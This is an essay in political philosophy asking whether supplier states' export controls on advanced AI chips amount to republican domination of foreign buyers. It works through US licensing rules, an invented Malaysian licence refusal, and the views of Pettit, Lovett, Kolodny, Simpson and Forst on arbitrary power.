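# Is well-meant oversight of AI chips by the states that supply them a form of domination?

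## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and what is domination?

Modern artificial intelligence runs on specialised computer chips, and only a few countries have the designs, machines and factories needed to make the most advanced ones. The governments of those countries, above all the United States, can decide which foreign buyers get advanced chips and on what terms. Some researchers and policy writers want these governments to use that power to keep AI safe for the whole world. Compute oversight is any use of control over chips to watch, limit or set conditions on what others do with AI, where "compute" means computing power.

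Republicanism, an old tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party, gives a reason to worry about this control even when the people in charge mean well. Republicans hold that you are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in your choices and you cannot check that power, however kind that person is. They call this condition domination. They developed the idea for slaves, subjects and employees, so applying it to chip exports takes some steps that they did not take.

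### Why chips are easier to control than data or software

AI developers need data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of the three for a government to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to four properties.

The holder of a chip can shut other people out. Anyone who downloads a published algorithm can copy it and pass it on for almost nothing, as the US government learned in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Nobody can copy a chip that way. Its owner can cut off other users by unplugging it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user is occupying. Chips are also easy to count and to rate by speed. Large numbers of them are hard to hide, because training a leading model takes thousands, housed in buildings that can cover several football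 fields and need a great deal of power and cooling. Finally, very few companies can make these chips.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips, the kind at issue here, made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. A government could therefore control them without restricting phones and laptops.

The table shows where the main production steps take place. The market shares come from Sastry and colleagues and from O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), and date from 2024 or earlier.

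| Step | Main companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, with over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors | United States |
| Lithography machines, which print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced AI chips; Samsung and Intel are its main rivals | Taiwan; South Korea and the United States |
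| High-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Other equipment, wafers and intellectual property | Many firms | Japan, South Korea, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States |

A supplier state is a state with legal power over one of these steps that others cannot easily replace. Replacement is slow, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop. China is trying to build its own supply chain, but in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) judged that China could not yet make enough leading-edge chips for its own needs and was unlikely to export many. A country that Washington turned away might therefore have had nowhere else to go, though Winter-Levy did not expect this to last for ever. Sastry and colleagues add that better algorithms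 each year reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, though the most capable models keep needing more.

### How a licence reaches a buyer abroad

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a given buyer or country. In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. Most AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so BIS would miss most of the trade if it could control only goods leaving American ports.

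The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by applying US export controls according to how a chip was made. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American software and machines, US law treats the chip as a product of US technology. The seller then needs a US licence to send it to any destination on the American list, even if the chip never enters the United States. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to destinations worldwide, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign manufacturers have good reason to obey because they cannot easily replace the American tools, and because BIS can put a disobedient firm on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence.

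These controls have covered Malaysia since 19 November 2026. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than normal to be diverted to forbidden users. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt, provided that certain reports go to BIS. BIS also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tougher licensing.

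The same rule also covers what the buyer does with the chips after the sale. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls previously did not stop a foreign data centre from renting computing power over the internet to customers who could not have bought the chips. Now the chips need a licence if the data centre is to supply a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other places under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the data centre bought the chips for other customers and changed its business later.

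Malaysia has a large economic stake in the US chip rules. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported RM123.5 billion for data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and said that projects relying on Chinese demand were under threat. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply.

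In an invented case, which this report calls the Malaysian case, an exporter applies for a US licence to ship 1,000 H200-class chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a BIS document, shows that the H200, an Nvidia chip, already needs a licence for China. It very probably falls under the new Malaysian requirement too. The company has no American parent, so the exemption does not help it. The order is small compared with the tens of thousands of chips used to train a leading model. The officials act in good faith, because they fear that the chips will end up training something dangerous.

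### The case for using the power well

Ordinary product regulation targets harmful use, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that this will work for the most dangerous AI. A trained model is a file that thieves can steal, and each copy runs on far less hardware than training took. A regulator who waits until a dangerous model is in use may therefore never find all the copies. They would prefer governments to also act earlier, while the developer still needs thousands of chips to train the model.

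The simplest thing governments could do at that point is monitor who holds which advanced chips, for instance through an international register. They could also direct compute towards beneficial projects or towards countries that lack it. The boldest proposals concern enforcement. A chip might carry a digital licence that a regulator has to renew, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses, or a very large training run might start only after several parties had each approved it. Sastry and colleagues call these enforcement ideas speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which of their proposals are desirable. The proposals are meant to benefit the public through safety and fairer access to AI.

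They also acknowledge that the same tools could entrench authoritarian regimes or let powerful companies make the state serve their interests. Their remedies include judicial review, public comment on draft rules and internal inspectors. But these are offered as domestic safeguards, so it is unclear how a company in Malaysia could use them.

O'Keefe, one of the nineteen, turned the idea into an international bargain later the same year. The model is Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, with chips in the place of enriched uranium. Member states would make three commitments:

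- to regulate the most advanced AI within their own borders, so as to prevent catastrophes;
- to share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, especially in the Global South, through subsidised access to models, computing capacity or cash;
- to stop non-members from undercutting the other two commitments, by means that include export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The third commitment gives members a reason to comply, since a member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe intends the scheme to benefit everyone, and says openly that it would also serve American security by competing with China's development offers. The scheme comes closer than the other proposals to addressing the republican worry. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to take the lead in saying which benefits they want, and suggests that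 members might agree on procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the stronger ones. Non-members would not be protected by such procedures, and could have high-risk models only on conditions that the members set.

Other proposals give more weight to American interests. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States harden its export controls while helping the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia build secure data centres, with safeguards to ensure that neither country overtakes the American lead in AI compute (CNAS 2025). The benefit to the rest of the world is less obvious, but Winter-Levy sets out an argument that could supply one. Rivalry between the United States and China already tempts both sides to cut corners, and if exports bring a third and fourth country to the frontier, everyone will have still less room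 for careful testing. On that view, an American lead is a kind of public good. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), published by the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, claims a different benefit, regional peace, for an American-led AI framework that Israel and Qatar both joined within 48 hours in January 2026.

The rule that covers the Malaysian buyer has narrower aims than the safety proposals. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies it by US national security and foreign policy, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The aims overlap, since some of the dangers BIS names, such as AI help with weapons of mass destruction, would worry people anywhere. Still, anyone who wants to use today's controls for the good of humanity is asking officials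 of one national government to take on that goal in addition to their national ones.

### The kindly master

Critics already call chip controls unjust. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* sets out three complaints: the controls tilt trade against poorer countries, they are coercive, and they hold back a resource that an interdependent world economy needs. These complaints all concern what the controls do to people, whereas republican political theorists start with what the holder of the power is able to do.

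Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master, who gives no orders, punishes nobody and lets the slave come and go. On the view that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous, freedom is the absence of interference, so the slave is largely free for as long as the master stays kindly. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the republican view, thinks this answer must be wrong. In an interview, the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *What Is Republicanism?* (2024), he uses Berlin's picture of a choice as a row of doors. Berlin requires that all the doors be open. Pettit also requires that there be no doorkeeper who could close one. The slave can walk through the open doors only with the master's permission, and so has every reason to keep the master happy.

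Non-domination, which a slave lacks, means that nobody holds unchecked power over you, whether or not they use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains that republicans think the evil lies in the slaver's capacity to interfere, not in any willingness to do so. But they do not object to all interference. Pettit supports laws that restrict people when those people effectively control the government that makes the laws. So the fact that a chip rule restricts people is not enough to make it domination.

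One of Pettit's historical examples is closer to export controls than slavery is. Defenders of British rule in America argued that the colonists had no special complaint, since people in Britain also had to obey Parliament's laws. Republicans replied that the British lived under their own laws, or at least their own government's, while the colonists lived under a foreign master. Pettit does not discuss chips, but the comparison carries over fairly easily. An American exporter and a Malaysian data-centre company must both live with BIS's decisions, but the exporter's owners can at least vote for the government that BIS serves.

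The two ideas of freedom also differ on when the problem in the Malaysian case begins. If freedom is non-interference, any complaint starts with the refusal, and declining to supply someone may not count as interference at all. If freedom is non-domination, approval would not have removed the problem, because the company would still have needed permission for its 1,000 chips and would have had to return to the same office for the next thousand. Even the trade minister's call for compliance is then harder to interpret, because outsiders cannot tell whether the minister agreed with the policy or was being prudent.

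The remaining question is whether a few states can legitimately hold power for everyone's safety when they answer to few of the people under it. A defender of compute oversight can accept everything republicans believe about the slave and still deny that the Malaysian buyer is in a comparable position. The buyer is a company that wants a product, it can go into another business, and the harm officials fear could fall on people everywhere.

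## Why would unchecked power be wrong if it is used well?

An export licence is far milder than slavery, so the case against chip controls needs an account of domination that does not rely on the example of slavery. Pettit's 2010 essay *A Republican Law of Peoples* offers one, extending the republican idea from persons to states. It starts from what it means to control someone's choice.

### Controlling a choice without touching it

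On this account, one party controls another's choice when it makes the other more likely to choose what the controlling party wants. Such control is often harmless. A friend who gives you honest reasons to sell your car may well persuade you, but you could have listened and still kept it. Control is "alien" when it works by reducing your ability to decide for yourself.

The most obvious form of alien control is interference. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes this to mean removing one of your options, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A penalty counts as replacing an option, since "speak out" and "speak out and lose your job" are different options.

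Alien control can also work without interference. In invigilation, the controller watches you and steps in only if you are about to choose the wrong thing. In intimidation, you believe someone may be watching, so you hold back or try to please them.

All three can happen to the Malaysian company. When BIS refuses the licence for 1,000 chips, that is interference, if withholding goods can count as such. If BIS had instead approved the order because it was satisfied with the customer list, while standing ready to refuse the next order if the list changed, the company would have done what it wanted, but under invigilation. Intimidation could happen before the managers order anything. Suppose a start-up with Chinese investors asks to rent computing power, which the rules allow, and the managers turn the start-up away because they guess that BIS would disapprove. No official asked them to, and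 BIS may never have heard of the company, so this intimidation would be very hard to find in any record of licence decisions.

Pettit argues that the power to block someone's choices changes their options even if it is never used. Suppose the company could rent its chips to local hospitals, rent them to a foreign AI developer, or train its own model, and an agency can block any of these plans. The company no longer has the option of renting to hospitals, only the option of renting to hospitals if the agency allows it. The same is true of the other two plans, even if the agency would happily allow all three. Similarly, an employer who could fire you for your political opinions but lets you talk freely at election time has given you permission to speak, which they can withdraw.

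Pettit holds that an agent can dominate others only if it knows about its power over them, though they need not know about it. A licensing office easily meets this condition.

### The benevolent despot

States threaten the freedom of other states as well as that of their own citizens, and one remedy would be for a single strong state to police the rest. In a 2010 essay, Pettit calls this the benevolent-despot solution and rejects it. The policing state would hold unchecked power over every other people, who would be safe only as long as it stayed benevolent. The republican objection does not depend on whether the state would stay benevolent, though one could also doubt that any state would do so for long.

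American compute oversight for the world's benefit would be a narrow version of this solution. It would police only one activity, and other supplier states could hinder parts of it. Within that area, though, a company in Malaysia would depend on American goodwill just as Pettit describes.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, extends Pettit's test to a superintelligent governor. On Rost's reading, even a perfectly benevolent one would dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its actions. Rost thinks that better institutions might not solve this, because people may be unable to tell when such a ruler is treating them arbitrarily. This difficulty in recognizing arbitrary treatment does not extend to export officials, whose reasons a Malaysian manager could understand if the officials gave them.

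### The critique in premises

Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, brings republican theory to AI, but is concerned with advertising and social media algorithms and the companies that run them. The critique of compute oversight therefore has to be put together from Pettit's general claims and some further claims about chips:

1. *From Pettit:* An agent dominates others in a choice if it can interfere in that choice at will, whether or not it ever does.
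2. *From Pettit:* Goodwill does not end domination. Only a check that does not depend on the power-holder's own will can end it.
3. *From Pettit:* A state can dominate other peoples as well as its own citizens.
4. *Applied to chips:* A supplier state that licenses advanced chips can interfere in what foreign buyers, and the people they serve, do with AI.
5. *Applied to chips:* Those people have no check on this power that the supplier state could not set aside.
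6. *Applied to chips:* Using the power for worldwide safety gives it a better purpose but adds no such check.
7. *Conclusion:* Compute oversight of this kind dominates the people abroad who are subject to it, even when officials use it well.

The claims about interference and missing checks are the most open to factual dispute, and republicans disagree about which checks would be good enough. Even if the argument is sound, it does not follow that supplier states should give up the power, since some other danger might be worse.

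Pettit thinks domination over a single choice is always somewhat bad, but becomes clearly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society. His examples include managing your own affairs, getting access to material resources and making contracts. Even for these liberties, he requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, not perfect security. He calls this the eyeball test.

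Buying an H200 chip would be an odd entry on a list of basic liberties. A critic of chip controls has to argue that computing power, like electricity, has become a material resource people cannot easily do without. Pettit's view allows for this argument, because he thinks the basic liberties vary with technology. The argument seems fairly weak for one data-centre company that has other lines of business open to it, but stronger for a whole country, and it would be stronger still if more ordinary work came to depend on AI.

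### Powers that nobody is likely to use

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that an unused power takes away freedom just by existing. According to *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), such critics think that the older view of freedom as non-interference can include everything worth keeping in the republican view, if we count how likely interference is over time. A power that its owner will almost certainly never use then takes away almost none of your freedom. Kramer's example is a gentle giant who could crush everyone nearby but prefers to live alone, foraging and meditating. The giant may dominate the neighbours, but it is hard to believe that they are less free.

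BIS is not much like the giant. A company that needs a licence cannot ship anything until an official decides, so BIS uses its power on every order. The risk of a refusal also grows with the number of orders. Suppose, for illustration, that BIS approves 95% of orders like this one and that the company will need ten approvals over the years. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting all ten is only about 60%. Carter and Kramer could therefore agree, without needing the word "domination", that the company has lost a good deal of freedom.

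The two sides part ways over a buyer who is nearly certain of approval. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans ignore probability, and their point is easier to see if the risk is split in two:

chance of interference = chance that the powerful party wants to interfere × chance that it succeeds if it wants to

Suppose one office has a 1% chance of wanting to block you and would certainly succeed if it tried. Another has a 50% chance of wanting to block you, but courts and rules would stop it 98 times out of 100. Your overall risk of being blocked is 1% in both cases, so someone who cares only about that risk should be indifferent. But republicans prefer the second office, because your safety from the first depends entirely on what its officials happen to want.

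Pettit now explains this by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If it is possible *that* someone will one day gain power over you, this should worry you only as much as it is likely. But if it is possible *for* someone to interfere with you now, you can also object to the power they already have, however unlikely they are to use it. By this test, Malaysian buyers were under American power even before the November 2026 rule, if BIS was already free to write such a rule whenever it chose.

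The usual argument for that second complaint is that people under a power have to flatter whoever holds it. But Carter and Kramer's side can count this as a loss of freedom too, since a company that must turn away a customer to keep its licence has lost the option of having both. That leaves the buyer who is safe, knows it and has no need to please anyone, and in this case the republican complaint seems rather weak. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, takes a middle course that suits chips better. She ties unfreedom to the risk of arbitrary interference, and gives a role to what people are warranted in believing about that risk. A data-centre company has to plan years ahead, under officials who will come and go, so it would struggle to show that its risk is negligible.

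### Too many masters

Simpson's more radical objection is that if the power to interfere makes someone your master, however well they behave, then you have masters everywhere and nobody can ever be free.

Simpson's argument uses three masters and one slave. No master is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could do it together. In one version, the first master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to join in, so the slave clearly depends on their refusal. In the next version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still under their power, because two of them would only need to change their minds, and he would still be wise to keep them friendly. Simpson compares the slave to a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste order, who draws water from a shared well in a village where people once lynched Dalits for it. The villagers have since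 come to reject caste, and the Dalit no longer thinks about the danger. But only their own consciences stop them from attacking, so if only outside checks count, he is no freer than before.

Simpson thinks Pettit cannot give the natural reply that a crowd has no power until it organises. Pettit relies on the people, who are also unorganised, to stop their own government from dominating them, by revolution as a last resort. Either the people have that power before they organise, in which case so does every potential gang, or they don't, in which case the state dominates everyone.

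Lovett and Pettit answer that a group can act together only if each member knows the others are willing and all can see a plan, such as a time and a place. Suppose two neighbours would each like to attack a woman who jogs through the park every evening, but could only manage it together. In a healthy society it is risky even to ask whether the other is willing, so they might come to have power over her but do not have it yet. White customers in a segregated café in the American South did have such power, because everyone there knew that if one of them ordered a Black visitor to leave, the others would help. Citizens who expect support when they protest against an abusive government can also act together. But they would get no support for an attack on a random neighbour, so their power to resist a government does not give them the power to persecute individuals.

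This seems right about the park, but it creates a problem. The slave with three kindly masters may be one conversation away from disaster, and Lovett and Pettit concede that he may have good reason to fear them. They say this fear is about the probability of future domination, so probability now explains part of what power was supposed to explain. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible but that its demand for protection is too vague for a definite verdict.

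The critique of compute oversight does not depend on how this debate is settled, because BIS already exists as an agency with staff, legal powers and a procedure for saying no. The debate matters more for the supplier states as a group. While they act separately, their joint power over everyone else may be only potential. A scheme like O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would give them a shared purpose, knowledge of each other's willingness to pursue it and an agreed way to cut outsiders off, which is roughly what Lovett and Pettit say a team needs. Better coordination might well make the world safer, but it would also combine several limited powers into one very large one.

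Their answer also leaves out foreigners. It protects freedom at home by relying on the citizens of a democracy to stand up to their own government, and it sets aside the possibility that international institutions might control states. Americans could conceivably stand up to BIS on their own behalf, but Malaysians are not among the citizens this answer relies on.

Simpson's positive conclusion is more awkward for the critique than the impossibility argument. He argues that because no institution can protect us from every possible gang, freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue, and people with enough inner restraint do not threaten it. That contradicts the premise that goodwill never ends domination, and it suggests that a conscientious licensing office might be harmless.

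Virtuous officials probably wouldn't be enough to make foreigners free in Simpson's sense, for two reasons. First, Simpson turns to virtue because institutions cannot check every group of people who might combine, but they can check a government office that issues licences. Second, the virtue he has in mind is fair dealing and public service within a political community. A conscientious BIS official serves American national security, and can refuse the Malaysian order for reasons that have nothing to do with Malaysia's good. To make foreigners free, officials would need a different virtue, one that would sometimes conflict with their job.

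### Domination or inferiority?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny agrees that something is wrong between master and slave, but thinks republicans have misdescribed it. *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (Kolodny, 2025) describes domination as an "unstable amalgam" of two separate concerns, one about protection from invasion and one about social hierarchy. His own theory relies heavily on the second. It holds that people have a claim not to be set beneath others in a hierarchy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Pecking Order* (2024), a review of his main book on the subject, describes such a hierarchy as made up of inequalities in power, authority or regard.

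If Kolodny is right, the critique of chip controls is somewhat weaker. He holds that only individual people can be one another's inferiors, so the United States cannot subordinate a Malaysian company or anyone else. The complaint would have to come from people in Malaysia and be about the American officials who decide for them. Kolodny allows such complaints, since a state is made up of people. But he thinks inequality is less objectionable when it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape. A manager who could move into another business therefore has a rather weak complaint.

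Other parts of Kolodny's theory are less favorable to the officials. Pettit lists Kolodny's conditions for officials to hold power over people without being their superiors. The officials must act for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules, answer to the people they govern, and give those people an equal opportunity to influence decisions. BIS does badly on the last two with respect to Malaysians, although Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary.

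Kolodny's theory, unlike Pettit's, also gives the critics a complaint that holds even if withholding chips is not interference. He imagines a society where drivers often pick up white hitchhikers and never Black ones. Refusing someone a lift does not seem to interfere with their choices, yet white people there have a power that Black people lack. Under the November rule's exemption, an American-owned data centre in Malaysia may get its chips without the licence that a Malaysian-owned one next door needs. This is much less serious than racism, and companies are not people. Still, the owners and staff of the Malaysian-owned company could complain that they stand lower than their neighbours.

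Pettit replies that slavery is wrong in several ways at once, so it can illustrate both complaints without showing that either is the real one. The two complaints call for different remedies. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law and customs of the time give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If her problem is inferiority, Torvald can solve it by being entirely well disposed towards her, and perhaps regretting his power, but if it is domination, somebody has to change the law. Similarly, BIS officials could do a lot about inferiority on their own initiative, by giving the company impersonal reasons for the refusal and holding American-owned buyers to the same standard. But the company would still have no protection against later officials, who might drop the practice.

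## When does a power count as arbitrary?

In everyday English, a decision is arbitrary if it is random or nobody can give a reason for it. The refusal in the Malaysian case is not arbitrary in this sense, because the officials have a safety reason for it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that republicans have never used the word to mean only power without reasons, and that Pettit now prefers to talk about control, which avoids suggesting that good reasons or purposes are enough to make power non-arbitrary.

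For republicans, a power is arbitrary if it is not suitably controlled, but they disagree about what counts as suitable control. The four answers that matter for chip exports focus on the interests of the people under the power, those people's control over it, the rules that limit it, and the reasons its holders must give. A supplier state could meet some of these standards by reforming its own laws, but others only by giving foreigners a part in its decisions.

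### Tracking people's interests

Pettit's best-known answer, in *Republicanism* (1997), is that interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to track the affected people's interests as those people judge them. *The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit 2006) explains that the relevant interests are the ones people are ready to avow, whether or not they ought to. So BIS could not avoid arbitrariness by deciding for itself what Malaysians should want.

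The word "forced" matters just as much, because an official might serve your interests by luck. Pettit compares non-arbitrary interference to Ulysses' sailors keeping him bound to the mast on his own orders.

The refusal might well serve Malaysians' interests as they see them, since most presumably do not want anyone to train a dangerous AI, in Malaysia or elsewhere. But BIS passes the test only if something would have stopped or penalized it had it ignored that interest. Pettit treats this as a matter of degree. A country that could retaliate, for example by holding up goods that American firms need, would be somewhat less dominated, though Pettit warns that an arms race in such defences could waste a lot of effort.

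Whose interests count depends on who is interfering. To avoid being arbitrary, a private person who interferes with you has to track your interests in particular, while a state has to track the common interests of its citizens. A tax can therefore be non-arbitrary even if you would rather keep the money. BIS fits neither description when it deals with a Malaysian company. If it is more like a private person, it has to track the company's own interests, and the company wants its chips. If it is more like a state, it has to track the common interests of everyone under its rules, which include safety from dangerous AI. The comparison with a state seems better, because policing a shared danger is a government's job. But Pettit does not discuss this case, and most of the people affected are not US citizens.

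The philosopher Christopher McMahon objects that reasonable people disagree about what their common interests require, so a fair procedure has to settle the matter, and whatever it produces will count as non-arbitrary. If experts reasonably disagree about whether 1,000 chips are dangerous, republicans could not criticise either answer. Pettit replies that a procedure's approval alone does not make a policy non-arbitrary. A good procedure tends to approve a policy because something already forces the policy to track common interests. Whether such a constraint exists is a question of fact, which people with different values can investigate together.

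That is a fair answer to McMahon, but it makes the test hard to use. An outsider can usually tell which interests an office is forced to track only by finding out who can force it.

### Control by the people under the power

Pettit has since emphasised control, in the 2010 essay on relations between peoples and more fully in *On the People's Terms* (2012). On this version, interference is not arbitrary if the people who undergo it control it and can call it off. If you ask a casino to turn you away at the door, and can cancel the request with a month's notice, the doorman who stops you tonight interferes with you on terms that you set and can end. A casino that turned you away out of kindness, without being asked, might serve your interests equally well, but you would have no control over its interference.

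Pettit requires a check on power to come from outside the person who holds it, with one narrow exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he will count an inner restraint if it disables that person in the way a deep-seated neurosis would.

Benefits such as worldwide safety cannot replace control either. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit distinguishes theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits or merits from theories that base it on whether the state's will dominates people. He argues that only the last kind, based on control, ensures that individuals are not dominated.

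It is less obvious how millions of people could control a government. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes three kinds of control that citizens need:

- Disciplinary control limits what officials can do in the first place. It includes the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights, and a duty to justify measures by considerations that all sides accept as relevant.
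- Contestatory control lets people challenge the government in the courts, the media and the streets, and requires that they have good information about what it is doing.
- Selectional control covers who holds office, through elections or through appointments under suitable constraints.

The people must also be able to amend this whole framework, with safeguards to stop any group from using an amendment to gain power over the rest.

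This standard is less demanding for BIS than it might sound. Pettit thinks that officials with one specialised task should usually be appointed, because elections would tempt them to please their supporters. So Malaysians would not need to vote for the head of BIS, but they would need officials whose instructions took account of them, a way to challenge decisions, and some part in changing the rules. They would also need to be given reasons that count for them, such as that a chip order could help someone build a biological weapon. A threat to American national security is not obviously such a reason.

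Pettit designed the framework for members of a single society and sets international questions aside in this essay, so applying it to foreign buyers of chips goes beyond what the essay covers.

### A say or a veto?

If everyone under a rule must control it, it might seem that anyone could block it. The Malaysian company would overturn the decision to refuse it chips, as would every other disappointed buyer, and the controls would be useless. If a safety rule needed the consent of 190 governments, and each independently had a 98% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about 2%.

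Pettit answers that people need an equal share in control, not a veto, which would let each of them stop a measure alone. Someone with an equal share can easily lose, but the system has to respond to them as much as to anyone else, and they can change or end the measure if enough other people join them. So "being able to call it off" means something different in public life, because you can repeal a tax only with others, whereas you can cancel your arrangement with the casino on your own.

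Pettit proposes the "tough-luck test" to tell whether the losers have a large enough share of control. Every law disappoints somebody, but the way it was made should give those people reason to think they may simply have been unlucky, rather than force them to conclude that a will hostile or indifferent to their interests is ruling them.

The manager of the Malaysian company could hardly call the refusal bad luck, because the November rule exempts American-owned buyers and nobody in Malaysia had a say in it. Suppose instead that the supplier states and the buyers' countries had agreed on the criteria, each with an equal say, and that the criteria applied to every buyer. The company might still get no chips, but the manager would have much less reason to resent the refusal.

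Republicans also have their own reason to reject vetoes. If one data-centre company could cancel a safety rule, it would be free of one master, but it would become the master of everyone the rule protected, because they would depend on its goodwill.

A veto is still appropriate in some relationships. You should be able to refuse a medical treatment on your own, because the decision concerns you in particular. The case for giving the Malaysian company only a share therefore assumes that chip licensing is a public matter, in which other people's safety is at stake. That assumption is fairly plausible for an order large enough to train a leading model. It is weaker for an order of 1,000 chips, and it would fail if the real purpose of a refusal were to protect American companies from competition.

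Another objection to shared control is that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most individual citizens do not control their state in any meaningful way. Republicans can reply that a fair share of control is enough, but fairness is a moral idea, and Pettit wants to define domination without relying on one. This is a serious problem for deciding whether citizens of a large democracy are free. It matters less for chip exports, because distinguishing an equal share of control from almost none does not require a theory of fairness.

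### Rules that everyone knows

Frank Lovett, who co-wrote the reply to Simpson with Pettit, has a less demanding test. *What counts as arbitrary power?* (Lovett 2012) argues for a procedural understanding of arbitrariness instead of a substantive one like Pettit's. Lovett's 2010 book on domination defines power as arbitrary to the extent that it is not reliably constrained by "effective rules, procedures, or goals that are common knowledge" to everyone concerned. A secret rule would fail this test, as would a published rule that officials can ignore. Democracy might turn out to be the best way to reduce domination, but Lovett thinks this needs a separate argument and does not follow from what the word means.

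Lovett imagines a society in which one group has gained most of the power and uses it for its own benefit. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group agrees, since the rules will favour it anyway. Lovett thinks the weaker groups now suffer less domination, although they still have no say.

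The supplier states could make a similar concession. Suppose Congress required BIS to approve any order below 2,000 chips within 60 days if the buyer passed a published list of checks, and let buyers enforce this in court. The Malaysian company could then plan its business without guessing what officials would like. A promise by BIS to be reasonable would achieve much less. In his 2010 book, Lovett denies that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all.

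But a law that permanently banned exports of all advanced chips to Malaysia would pass this test too, provided that everyone knew about it and the courts enforced it. Critics usually cite much worse cases, such as Jim Crow (racial segregation in the American South) and South African apartheid, both of which relied heavily on law. In 2010 Lovett accepted that such regimes might stop being dominating if they strictly followed explicit rules. They would still be oppressive, but a concept other than domination would have to explain why.

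This reply is consistent, but it means the rules test offers little to the victims of a bad rule. However, Lovett (2016) argues in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* that republicans should treat reducing poverty and economic inequality as equally pressing at home and abroad, because of how these are related to domination. If a permanent ban kept Malaysia poor, Lovett could still object to it on that ground. In a 2022 book, Lovett says that any public constraint on someone's ability to frustrate your choices might count towards reducing domination. On that reading, good rules leave a buyer less dominated than before, which is a more modest claim and easier to accept.

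### Reasons that people cannot reject

Rainer Forst, a German philosopher in the Frankfurt School tradition, starts from the idea that people have a right to justification. Those who hold power over you owe you reasons that you could not reasonably reject, and you must have the standing to demand them. Forst judges these reasons by two criteria, reciprocity and generality. Under reciprocity, no one may claim for themselves what they deny to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. Under generality, the reasons must take into account the objections of everyone concerned.

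Reciprocity might require American officials who defend the exemption for American-owned buyers to accept the same treatment from other supplier states. The Netherlands could, for instance, let Dutch-owned factories in the United States buy ASML's lithography machines freely while requiring American-owned factories to apply for a licence. If the officials would reject that rule, they owe the Malaysian company another reason for the exemption, perhaps that they can more easily inspect companies with an American parent. That might be a good reason, but the company would need a chance to answer it, for example by offering to accept the same inspections.

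On Forst's approach, as on some others, domination involves a claim to authority as well as superior force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mob boss who wants protection money and does not care whether the shopkeeper thinks it is due. On most such theories, the mob boss does not dominate the shopkeeper, but a patriarch who expects his family to recognise a duty to obey does dominate them. BIS is like the patriarch in this one respect, because it acts under law and expects foreign firms to treat its rules as binding.

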